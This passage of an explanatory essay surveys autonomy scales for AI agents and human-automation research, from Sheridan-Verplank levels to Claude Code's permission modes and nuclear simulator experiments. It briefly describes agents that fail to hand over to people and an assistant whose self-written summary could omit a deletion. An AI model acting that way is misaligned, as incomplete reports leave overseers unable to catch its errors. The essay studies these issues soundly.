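| Collaborator | Edits the plan and the work, and can take over | 1 for her steps, about 7 for the agent's | The ten levels don't cover working in parallel or taking over midway |
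| Consultant | Answers questions, comments, pauses, requests changes | 5 for the plan, 7 for most steps | She can contribute new ideas, but level 5 only lets her accept or refuse |
| Approver | Approves flagged actions, and chooses some of the flags | 5 for flagged actions, 7 or 8 for the rest | Each action has a match, but the job as a whole has no single level |
| Observer | Reads the log, and can switch the agent off | 8 | The off switch stops everything, and level 8 doesn't include one |

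Most of the mismatches arise because the 1978 scale grades one decision, while the five roles describe a whole job. The older scale is more precise about when the person is informed. At level 9 the machine decides whether to inform the person, and none of the five roles is defined that way. But an agent that writes its own summary of a long job does something similar, because it chooses what to mention. If the summary leaves out row 9, an approver and a collaborator could both miss the deletion.

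### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They rely mainly on the thought experiment in which one agent fits all five levels. The way developers build agents also makes this plausible. Anthropic describes an agent as a model combined with tools, an environment and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails. The harness for an agent that files expenses might include a rule that the user must confirm each submission. Deleting that rule would raise the agent's level of autonomy without changing the model.

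*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives two systems in use at ExxonMobil two ratings each, one for what the system can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete a repair from a general goal, but a person has to approve consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, since nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. In both cases the company held the system one level below its rated capability. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the lower level gave better results.

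Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation should allow. Feng and colleagues put less weight on capability, and note that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The two positions are compatible if the limit depends on the task.

A harder problem for the design-choice claim is that some levels require a particular ability. An approver's agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. A developer can handle emails with a fixed rule, but no list will cover every action that could matter. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but reached only level 2 on Mirsky's 2025 scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, and these agents couldn't do so reliably. Feng's scale would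 probably put them higher because it measures how little they involved the user, and the two scales differ most in how they rate an agent that doesn't ask for help when it should.

The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't fit well with their claim that an agent's autonomy can be a design choice separate from its capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the tester first gives an agent a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. But a strong agent designed to wait for approval will stall in the first round, and a weak agent may fail the same round because it gets stuck. Both could pass the second round and receive level 4, one because of its design and the other because of its limits. Lowering the required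 success rate could also raise an agent's level without changing how it works with the user.

Usage data offer modest support for separating autonomy from capability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas autonomy that depended only on capability should have jumped with each new model. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work, though the product was improving too. From mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

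*Soei* (2026) proposes restricting the developer's choice of level. An agent would earn each level for a particular class of tasks by meeting set targets on tests, and would lose it automatically if its results worsened, for instance after a model upgrade. This is sensible because the claim leaves out capability. A developer can give almost any agent a high level of autonomy, but the agent's capability determines whether it will do the job acceptably at that level.

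### Other scales for the same agents

Feng's scale had a well-known predecessor from researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) defined six levels by the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They held that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels but does not determine which level people should use. A learner driver, for example, may need a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are available.

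The shared vocabulary can mislead readers. In the 2023 scale, a consultant is an AI that helps when the user calls on it, which is close to Feng's operator level. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, and the AI does most of the work. The 2023 scale reserved "agent", its top level, for fully autonomous AI, which nobody had yet built, but people now use the word for systems that often stop to ask for permission.

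Morris and colleagues criticised earlier scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, for taking the computer's perspective. The criticism is fair for the condensed list of ten levels, but less fair for the original table, which had a column for the person.

In 2026 several groups wrote scales for particular uses, and programming received the most attention. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, defined six levels by what the developer still approves:

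| Level | What the developer approves |
|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Each suggestion, before it enters the file |
| L1, guided generation | Whether to copy each fragment of code into the project |
| L2, multi-file editing | Each set of proposed changes |
| L3, tool-using agent | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4, autonomous agent | The finished result |
| L5, self-directed agent | The agent's policies, and exceptions to them |

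They single out two boundaries as important for security. At L3 the agent starts running commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine. At L4 the developer reviews only the outcome, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. Emailing the sales chart crosses a similar boundary, because the chart leaves the sheet.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels by an agent's authority instead of by approval. The levels add, roughly in this order, the authority to carry out a task, break it into smaller tasks, start new ones, and change how the team works together. The same agent can have different levels in different situations. The paper also matches its levels to the ten-level scale. A "delegated executor", which may only carry out tasks, corresponds to levels 5 and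 6, and a "proactive actor", which may also divide and start tasks, corresponds to levels 6 and 7.

The match is only approximate, as they acknowledge, because starting a task is different from acting without consent. An agent might notice a duplicate order that nobody had asked about and request permission to delete it. That agent would be a proactive actor, but the deletion would be at level 5.

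An agent's risk depends on more than its level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng's five roles as one input and scores agents on twelve other dimensions, including how reversible their actions are and how sensitive their data is. Either full autonomy or the top score on any single dimension puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers. A system that only advises doctors can therefore be in the highest tier because it handles patient records, even though its level of autonomy alone would suggest a lower risk.

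### One product, several levels

Jha and colleagues say that their levels describe how people use an agent, and that the same agent can work at L2 or L4. Claude Code, as of late 2026, shows how this happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes or mentions several settings:

| Setting | What happens before the agent acts | Nearest role for the user |
|---|---|---|
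| Manual approval | The user accepts or refuses individual actions | Operator, though the agent does more of the planning |
| Plan approval | The user accepts or rejects a proposed plan | Consultant |
| Auto mode | A separate automated check allows or blocks each action | Approver |
| Bypass permissions | The agent acts without permission prompts | Close to observer, though the user can change the setting |

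Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Its automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. OpenAI's Codex, a competing agent, has settings called Auto-review and Full Access.

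Auto mode doesn't fit neatly into any of the five roles, because software now gives most of the approvals. Feng's scale measures how much the agent involves the user, so an agent that acts unchecked would get the same level as one whose every action passes a separate check. The difference matters for safety, but the user doesn't learn more about the work or direct it more closely because of the check.

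Product names are an even poorer guide to the level. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues classified GitHub Copilot Agent at the consultant level, two levels above Microsoft Copilot.

Vendors, administrators and users can all choose the level. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, including those for work other than programming. Users can switch to another mode, and an administrator can set the default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. A user who doesn't change the mode may therefore be working at a level that her employer or the vendor chose.

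## Whether more automation has to mean less control

On nearly all of these scales, each step up gives the machine more to do and leaves the user less to decide. It is easy to conclude that automation and control are opposite ends of one line, so that anyone who wants more help has to accept less say. The inference goes like this:

1. A task consists of a fixed set of functions.
2. Either the person or the machine performs each function, so automating one takes it away from the person.
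3. A person's control over the task is the share of the functions she performs.
4. Therefore, the more the machine does, the less control she has.

On the ten-level scale, more automation of a single decision means less user control by definition. An assistant that deletes row 9 of the orders sheet and then tells the user (level 7) gives her less control over the deletion than one that waits for her approval (level 5).

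The inference from more automation to less control is much weaker for a whole task. A lift passenger does none of the lifting but still chooses the floor, while an assembly-line worker may do nearly everything by hand and control neither the pace nor the product. A person's share of the work is therefore a poor measure of their control. A person and a computer can also share a single function, as they already could in the Endsley-Kaber scheme, and a surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control of an incision than she had without it.

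### New work for the person

The assumption that a task has a fixed set of functions may be the weakest part of the argument. Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked it in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of list that Fitts and colleagues drew up. Methods based on such lists assume substitution, in which the machine takes over some of the work and the rest stays the same. Dekker and Woods objected that automation's real effects are qualitative, since people have to adapt their skills and routines, and that a count of who does what therefore misses the most important change.

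In airliners, for example, a computer called the flight management system stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. This relieves pilots of much calculating and steering, but they must program the route, check the entries and reprogram the computer when air traffic control changes the plan. One airline told a working group advising the FAA that controllers changed about nine in ten flights from what the crew had entered. The group's report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), cites a Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots repeatedly had difficulty with tasks on this computer during their first six months on an aircraft type. A designer who listed an older cockpit's functions and marked the automated ones would miss these new tasks.

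People also do some of the new tasks badly. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) applies this point to level 2 of the SAE driving scale, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver must also judge when the system is fit to use and take over at once when it isn't. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a two-person team who never sees the instructions, has to finish the job without warning if their partner fails, and takes all the blame for a bad result.

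On the scale, a level 2 driver has a larger role than a level 3 driver, because only the level 2 driver has to supervise the automation. But she may not be aware enough of the traffic to use her authority. *Unsafe At Any Level* is an opinion article based on earlier research, and it doesn't compare drivers at the two levels. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that lowering the level of automation will restore control by itself.

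### Two axes instead of one

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to treating control as whatever remains after the machine has taken its share. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that designers had thought they must choose a point on a line between human control and automation, and that his own textbook had repeated the idea. He proposed two separate axes, each running from low to high. His examples include these:

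| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | An airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could react | A phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the user frames the picture |
| **Low automation** | A mousetrap | Playing the piano |

Shneiderman often, but not always, recommends combining high automation with high human control. Exceptions include airbags, which must deploy before anyone could approve them, and piano playing, which people want to do themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of one automatic system that the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have an interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear sensor detects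 that the plane is on the ground.

His most detailed example is a device that gives painkillers to hospital patients, with one design for each corner:

- **Low automation, low control:** a drip bag delivers a fixed amount.
- **High automation, low control:** a machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, although these don't measure how much pain she feels.
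- **Low automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over a few hours.
- **High automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose based on her condition. It also explains the limits, and a control centre monitors hundreds of these devices across the hospital.

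Shneiderman rates both trigger designs as high in human control, but they give the patient control over different things. With the simple trigger, her squeezes determine how much of the drug she gets, up to the safety limits. With the automated one, she decides when to ask for relief but gives up control of the dose to the software, probably for good reasons.

So Shneiderman seems mainly to mean control over goals and limits, rather than over each step. A lift passenger chooses the floor but not the speed, and a householder sets the temperature but doesn't switch the boiler on and off. Automation can improve this kind of control, since a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees more reliably than a person could by hand. It usually reduces the number of steps a person has to choose, but a designer can still let the user choose them. The camera focuses automatically, but if it settles on a bush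 instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person's face.

Lifts and thermostats are easy cases because the user's goal is easy to state. Pressing "5" fully specifies where a passenger wants to go, and few passengers care how the lift gets there. When a user asks an assistant to "chart our best-selling products", the choice between units and money is part of the goal, though it may look like a minor step. A user who leaves every step to the assistant therefore also hands over some of the goal.

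Shneiderman acknowledged much of this difficulty. He said that combining high automation with high control for complex, poorly understood tasks was at the research frontier, and he called for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without such measures, placing a product on his chart is a matter of judgement, and vendors will be tempted to put their own products in the best corner. He also left open how people will keep their skills and stay alert when they act less often.

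### Designing for dependence

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" In 2018, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich offered a method for answering it called coactive design, whose main tool is interdependence analysis. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes it as a way to decide what "should" be automated, based on how the machine will interact with the person. It requires data on what each can do and on the planned workflow. For each step, the designer considers whether either could do it alone, whether the other could improve the result, and what each would need to see or be able to change for that help to work.

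Rows 6 and 9 may be duplicates. The assistant can find matching rows much faster than the user can, but only she knows that this customer often places the same order twice in a week. Neither is reliable alone, so the assistant should show her both rows, with their dates and the customer's name, and let her decide.

A designer who thought only about levels might choose level 5 and show a box that reads "Delete 1 duplicate row?" with an accept button. Both designs are at level 5, but the box doesn't show the user which row would be deleted, so she can't use what she knows about the customer. Interdependence analysis would help a designer notice this problem, which can't be seen from the level alone.

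Shneiderman argues that designers should treat computers as support for human activity, with people clearly responsible for the result. He objects to calling computers teammates or "co-active partners". For the duplicate order, though, the two approaches would lead to much the same screen.

A more practical limitation is that the analysis needs a list of steps. That requirement is reasonable for a control room, but a general assistant receives requests that its designer never foresaw. The designer could analyse common kinds of step, such as deleting data or sending messages, but would have to accept that the analysis wouldn't cover every step.

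### Levels in cockpits and on drilling rigs

According to the 2013 report to the FAA, several airlines first wrote policies for pilots that defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. They concluded from experience that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, which flies the aircraft, separately from the autothrottle, which controls engine power. They can also combine these in various ways with the flight management system and the flight director, which displays guidance. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

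If each of the four features were either on or off, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In a true hierarchy, each level would keep every feature of the level below and add at least one, so there could be at most five levels, from no features to all four. At least 11 combinations would be left out. For example, autopilot without autothrottle is neither more nor less automated than autothrottle without autopilot.

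The missing combinations can matter in an emergency. Some airlines told confused pilots to turn off all the automation and fly manually until they understood what was happening. The working group thought this could be too simple, because with some aircraft it might be better to disengage the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. An AI assistant can also have independent settings. A user might let it read her email freely, require her approval for each change to a spreadsheet, and forbid it to send anything, and no single level would describe that arrangement well.

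Drilling engineers judged levels of automation even less favourably. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented the 1978 levels and the Endsley-Kaber levels, which a technical group had been reviewing over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the concept was an abstraction that wasn't "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

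This is only an anecdote told by two critics of levels, and an audience's silence is weaker evidence than a survey. The airline evidence is better because the companies had trained people with the definitions and flown with them. Still, it is limited to several airlines, which dropped the rigid levels but kept written policies on automation.

The levels approach seems to have succeeded for cars, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE scheme is simple partly because it excludes some systems that act on the car's speed and direction, such as automatic emergency braking and some lane-keeping assistance. Two cars can therefore both be at level 0 even if only one will brake by itself to avoid a crash. The exclusion is defensible if the scheme is meant to show who is driving from minute to minute, and Jamieson and Skraaning allow that it may be a useful simplification. It is much less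 helpful to a regulator or buyer who wants to know when the car can overrule the driver.

### Refine the levels or drop them

David Kaber, who devised the ten-level scheme with Endsley, defended levels of automation in the lead article of a journal's 2018 special issue. He accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results. According to a summary by the engineering news site EE World, he also noted the criticisms that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. But he thought researchers should improve the levels instead of abandoning them, because they are handy and designers have nothing better.

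He proposed making the levels more descriptive. Each level would specify the division of work in more detail and give its likely effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He reworked the SAE levels as an example, and his version of level 3 gave the driver a larger part in navigating, watching the road and monitoring the system.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, replied in the same issue. They questioned how useful a model could be if it predicted poorly, and whether anyone should use such a model to design safety-critical systems. They also said the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep the model, because attachment to the old idea was discouraging people from looking for a new one. Adding detail, they argued, wouldn't help if the concept was faulty. The underlying dispute was whether laboratory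 results with students hold for professionals doing complex work.

They also doubted that anyone could collect enough data. This is a serious problem for Kaber's remedy, because finer distinctions multiply the number of designs to test. Four stages with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 designs, and four stages with five levels each give 5⁴ = 625, before a researcher varies the task or the participants.

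Much of the disagreement depends on what levels are for. They can be useful as a vocabulary even if they predict nothing, just as "part-time" describes a job without predicting how well anyone will do it. SAE International claims little more than this for its standard, which, as quoted by Canellas and Haga, "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". They also quote Sheridan's remark that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". The critics' case is strongest against using a level to predict how much a user will notice or how well she will take over.

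The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Jamieson and Skraaning observed that levels may not last beyond the early, conceptual phase of design. A year later, Kaber assigned the original levels to that same phase, as a first sketch of who could do what. He recommended interdependence analysis for the later phases, when designers work out the details and test prototypes. The two sides still disagree about his more descriptive version of the levels, which he also wanted designers to use in the detailed phase. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could adapt the idea of a degree of automation to meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

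### An assistant with a plan and an undo button

Suppose an assistant does all the work of charting the five best-selling products. Before it starts, it shows the user a plan that she can edit: remove duplicate orders, total the units for each product, sort the totals, and chart the top five. Afterwards, she can undo any step.

The user does almost none of the work, but she can change "units" to "sales value" or strike out the removal of duplicates, and either edit could change the chart completely. On the ten-level scale, the assistant is at about level 5 for the plan and level 7 for the steps. Shneiderman would presumably rate it high in both automation and human control, and I agree as far as control over goals and limits is concerned.

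Her control over individual steps is less certain, because it depends on how much detail the plan gives. She could approve "Remove duplicate orders" without realizing that the assistant would delete row 9, which was a genuine repeat order. If she had cleaned up the sheet by hand, she would have seen both rows. A plan that listed every row would solve this for a small sheet, but it would be too long to read for 10,000 orders.

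Undoing one step can leave later steps outdated, because they depend on it. If she restores row 9, one product's total rises, and that product may now belong in the top five. Unless the assistant also repeats the later steps, the sheet will be correct but the chart will be outdated. Being able to undo every step is therefore less useful than being able to change one step and have the assistant redo the later ones.

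The advice to design for dependence is most useful here. The plan could leave out how the assistant sorts the totals, since the user has nothing to add. It should include rows 6 and 9 and a question about what "best-selling" means, because she knows things about both that the assistant doesn't. The assistant would still do all the sorting, adding and drawing, and she would have more control than with the original plan. As Dekker and Woods would expect, she would also have new work, because she has to read the plan and think about it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do so. A user who accepts the plan unread has little more control over what happens to row 9 than if the assistant had deleted it and told her afterwards.

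## What happens when automation that usually works goes wrong

A user has less reason to read a plan closely if the last fifty were fine. After the assistant has made correct deletions for three months, the owner of the orders sheet is less likely to catch a wrong one than she would have been in her first week.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. *The ironies of human factors* (Dekker, 2025) defines an irony in her sense as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Designers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, but they leave people the jobs nobody has worked out how to automate, including taking over when the automation can't cope. Bainbridge pointed out that taking over needs more skill than normal running, since something unusual has happened, but the operator has had less practice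 than before.

She also noticed that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Anyone who asks an assistant for a formula they couldn't have written is in much the same position.

### How good automation can weaken the person

Researchers explain the out-of-the-loop problem by a chain of causes, roughly as follows:

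1. The automation works nearly every time.
2. The person checks it less often or less carefully.
3. She loses track of the state of the task and of what the automation is doing.
4. Over weeks or months, she also gets out of practice at doing the task herself.
5. When the automation fails, she notices late, and then takes over slowly or does the wrong thing.

Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose checking a chart takes two minutes and always reveals any error. If one chart in ten is wrong, the user finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking, but if only one in 200 is wrong, finding each error takes 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, which most people would rather spend on something else.

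Complacency means checking less than the task requires, so an experimenter who wants to demonstrate it has to decide how much checking would have been enough. A missed error doesn't prove complacency, because someone who sensibly checks one chart in five will still miss most of the errors.

Slides from the US National Academies distinguish complacency from automation bias. A complacent person stops monitoring the process and so misses the failure. A person with automation bias follows the machine's recommendation without looking at the data behind it. The owner of the orders sheet would be complacent if she stopped checking the charts against the sheet. She would show automation bias if she opened the sheet, saw a request to delete row 9, and clicked "accept" without comparing the two rows. The assistant's silence could also mislead her, for example if she assumed that no orders were cancelled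 this month because it hadn't flagged any.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both problems in 2010. They found complacency mainly where other tasks competed for people's attention, as they usually do in an office. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They concluded that the two problems overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling users to be careful will probably achieve little, and designers would do better to show users where errors are likely.

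Even a person who keeps watching can lose track of what is happening. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped choose a route. The level of automation ranged from none to full. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been choosing manually.

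When asked about the situation, people under full automation had registered the facts well enough but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed the problem mainly on people receiving answers instead of working them out, and less on inattention. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation. The result suggests that watching an agent's steps scroll past may not be enough to keep users in control.

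Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment with their ten levels complicated this account. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times. Automating implementation helped most while everything worked, but people recovered worse from failures when the computer had been handling implementation. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did it alone. People had better situation awareness, not worse, when the computer selected the option. Perhaps being relieved of one decision gave them more time to monitor the situation, an advantage they might lose if given another task.

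*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for leaving the final decision to the person. It compared manual control of a simulated weapons task with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. This suggests that they were more alert, but it doesn't show that they would recover well after a failure.

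### Eighteen experiments, combined by rank

Experiments like these are mostly small, and their results conflict. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the best-known attempt to combine the results, a meta-analysis that three of these researchers published in 2014. The meta-analysis tested the claim that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This claim is called the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

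The 2014 team found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by how well people performed. Conditions that didn't differ significantly received tied ranks. The team then used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order).

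Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest improves performance. There are three pairs of conditions to compare:

- **Low and medium:** automation differs, but performance is tied.
- **Low and high:** the more automated condition does better.
- **Medium and high:** the more automated condition does better.

Two pairs agree with the claim that more automation helps, and none disagrees. The formula, which corrects for ties, is

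τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

where C is the number of pairs that agree, D is the number that disagree, A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B is the number that differ in performance. Here C = 2, D = 0, A = 3 and B = 2, so τ = 2/√6 = .816.

This value doesn't indicate how much the highest degree of automation helped. It would be .816 whether people finished a second sooner or an hour sooner, as long as the difference was significant. It would also be .816 if medium and high automation helped equally and only the low condition did worse. An experiment with two conditions can only produce a tau of −1, 0 or +1, so a tau of 1 may reflect a simple design rather than a strong effect.

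The team averaged the values across experiments, giving each experiment equal weight.

| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | Rose with automation | Little or no relation | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

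The routine benefit is clear. The other results are in the predicted direction but are much less secure. The team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in that direction, and obtained p-values of .031 for the return to manual work, .049 for situation awareness and .056 for workload. Two-tailed tests would double these values, leaving only the routine benefit below the usual threshold of .05. One-tailed tests are defensible when there is a firm theoretical prediction, but Endsley and Kaber had already found that awareness can rise with automation.

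The team also looked for a point where the trade-off sharpens. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these, the mean tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual work. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember words they produced better than words they only read. The team therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor recovery would be a serious problem.

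The −.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual work, with values of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. One of the two experiments studied people who were short of sleep. These two experiments also account for much of the overall result, because the mean for the other seven is only −.17. The +.68 is based on more evidence, and the values in the published table average slightly higher, at +.74.

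Decent evidence shows that choosing actions for people helps while the automation works, but there is only suggestive evidence that it leaves them much worse off when the automation stops working. The team was also sceptical of the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation. They found no level low enough to give the benefits without the drawbacks, so a designer who picks a medium level may just be accepting some of the drawbacks in exchange for some of the benefits.

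### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments relied on students. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of levels of automation who work on nuclear control rooms, looked at the other four separately and found little sign of a trade-off. For air traffic controllers, tau was zero on every measure. Airline pilots performed better with more automation in routine conditions, while military personnel who planned routes for drones performed worse. But only the controller study measured how people coped after returning to manual work, so the comparison mainly shows how little researchers had tested professionals.

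In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures with the help of a computer system at four degrees of automation, starting with manual work. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the trade-off predicts that it falls. Workload didn't fall, and the crews dealt with a fault about equally well at every degree.

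Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenario in more detail in 2024, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then brought the relief system into action again. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble once more. Each time, a quick response would stop the plant from losing coolant.

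Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test of the trade-off. They had five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that supported the crew did not. The trade-off is about what happens when the support itself stops or gives bad advice.
- The experiment included no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.
- With only eight crews, it might have missed a real difference in how they handled the fault.
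- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight.

The type of failure matters a great deal for an office assistant. Suppose an assistant preparing the monthly sales report stops because a supplier's file is missing. The user has to find the file, and she may have more time to do so if the assistant handles the rest of the job well. Alternatively, the assistant might find all the files but fail to sort the table, and then chart the wrong five products. The nuclear experiment resembles the missing-file case. The procedure system couldn't continue past the stuck valve because the conditions for its next step weren't met,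 and a halt is itself a warning. The result is encouraging about faults that stop the work, but it provides little evidence about errors that give no warning.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address the objection about sample size, they added equivalent data from two more test scenarios. They calculated that the larger dataset had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. Neither response time (p = .78) nor task performance (p = .70) differed significantly between degrees of automation. This makes the result harder to attribute to having too few crews, but a smaller effect remains possible and could still matter in a nuclear plant.

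They also had a general answer to the objection about what failed. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. After studying airline accidents, they proposed several types of failure, three of which can be translated for an office assistant:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | What it could be on the orders sheet |
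|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses a function | The assistant crashes halfway through sorting |
| Systemic | The automation meets bad input or conditions its designers didn't plan for | It adds up the units correctly, but from last month's file |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides what the automation is doing or can do | It is set to delete duplicates without asking, and nothing on the screen shows this |

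On this view the stuck valve was a legitimate test, since operators care whether they still have working support, not which component failed. Endsley, who joined the dispute in 2024, accepted that the valve represented many real failures, though she shared most of the other objections. Skraaning and Jamieson's types of failure are useful because a person may respond quite differently to each. A crash is obvious, while a total calculated from last month's file looks exactly like a correct one. Experimenters have rarely studied systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving research that found only two experiments on them.

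Endsley added that the crews rated the readings only after each scenario had ended, when they might already have worked out what was wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve had troubled the crews throughout, so they weren't recalling an isolated event. They also said that no measure of awareness is well validated for this kind of work. That is a fair defence of using an imperfect measure, but it also makes a strong conclusion harder to support. The rise in awareness was fairly large, accounting for 30% of the variation in the scores. But the scores measured how far operators agreed with experts about which readings were important, which is only part of knowing the state of the plant.

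Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about routine performance, since an experiment that doesn't measure it can't show a trade-off or rule one out. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the crews' task result under routine performance in their 2018 table, but by 2020 they were treating it as performance during a failure. This shows how hard it can be to classify a situation in which the plant is broken but the automation is working as designed.

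Other nuclear research doesn't resolve the matter. Qing Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. The highest level of automation gave good performance and a lower workload, but reduced situation awareness. A literature review described in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* found that more automation generally improved performance, but that a fixed level of automation often made no significant difference to workload or awareness. Most of the studies it covered hadn't measured awareness.

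By 2024 both sides agreed that experiments should include more realistic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson had begun to test how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. They quoted a critic, the psychologist Shayne Loft, who admitted that most laboratory studies, including his own, present a fixed number of failures at random. Participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when it will fail. Professionals who use a system for years can learn which conditions cause trouble, which may be one reason they cope better than students.

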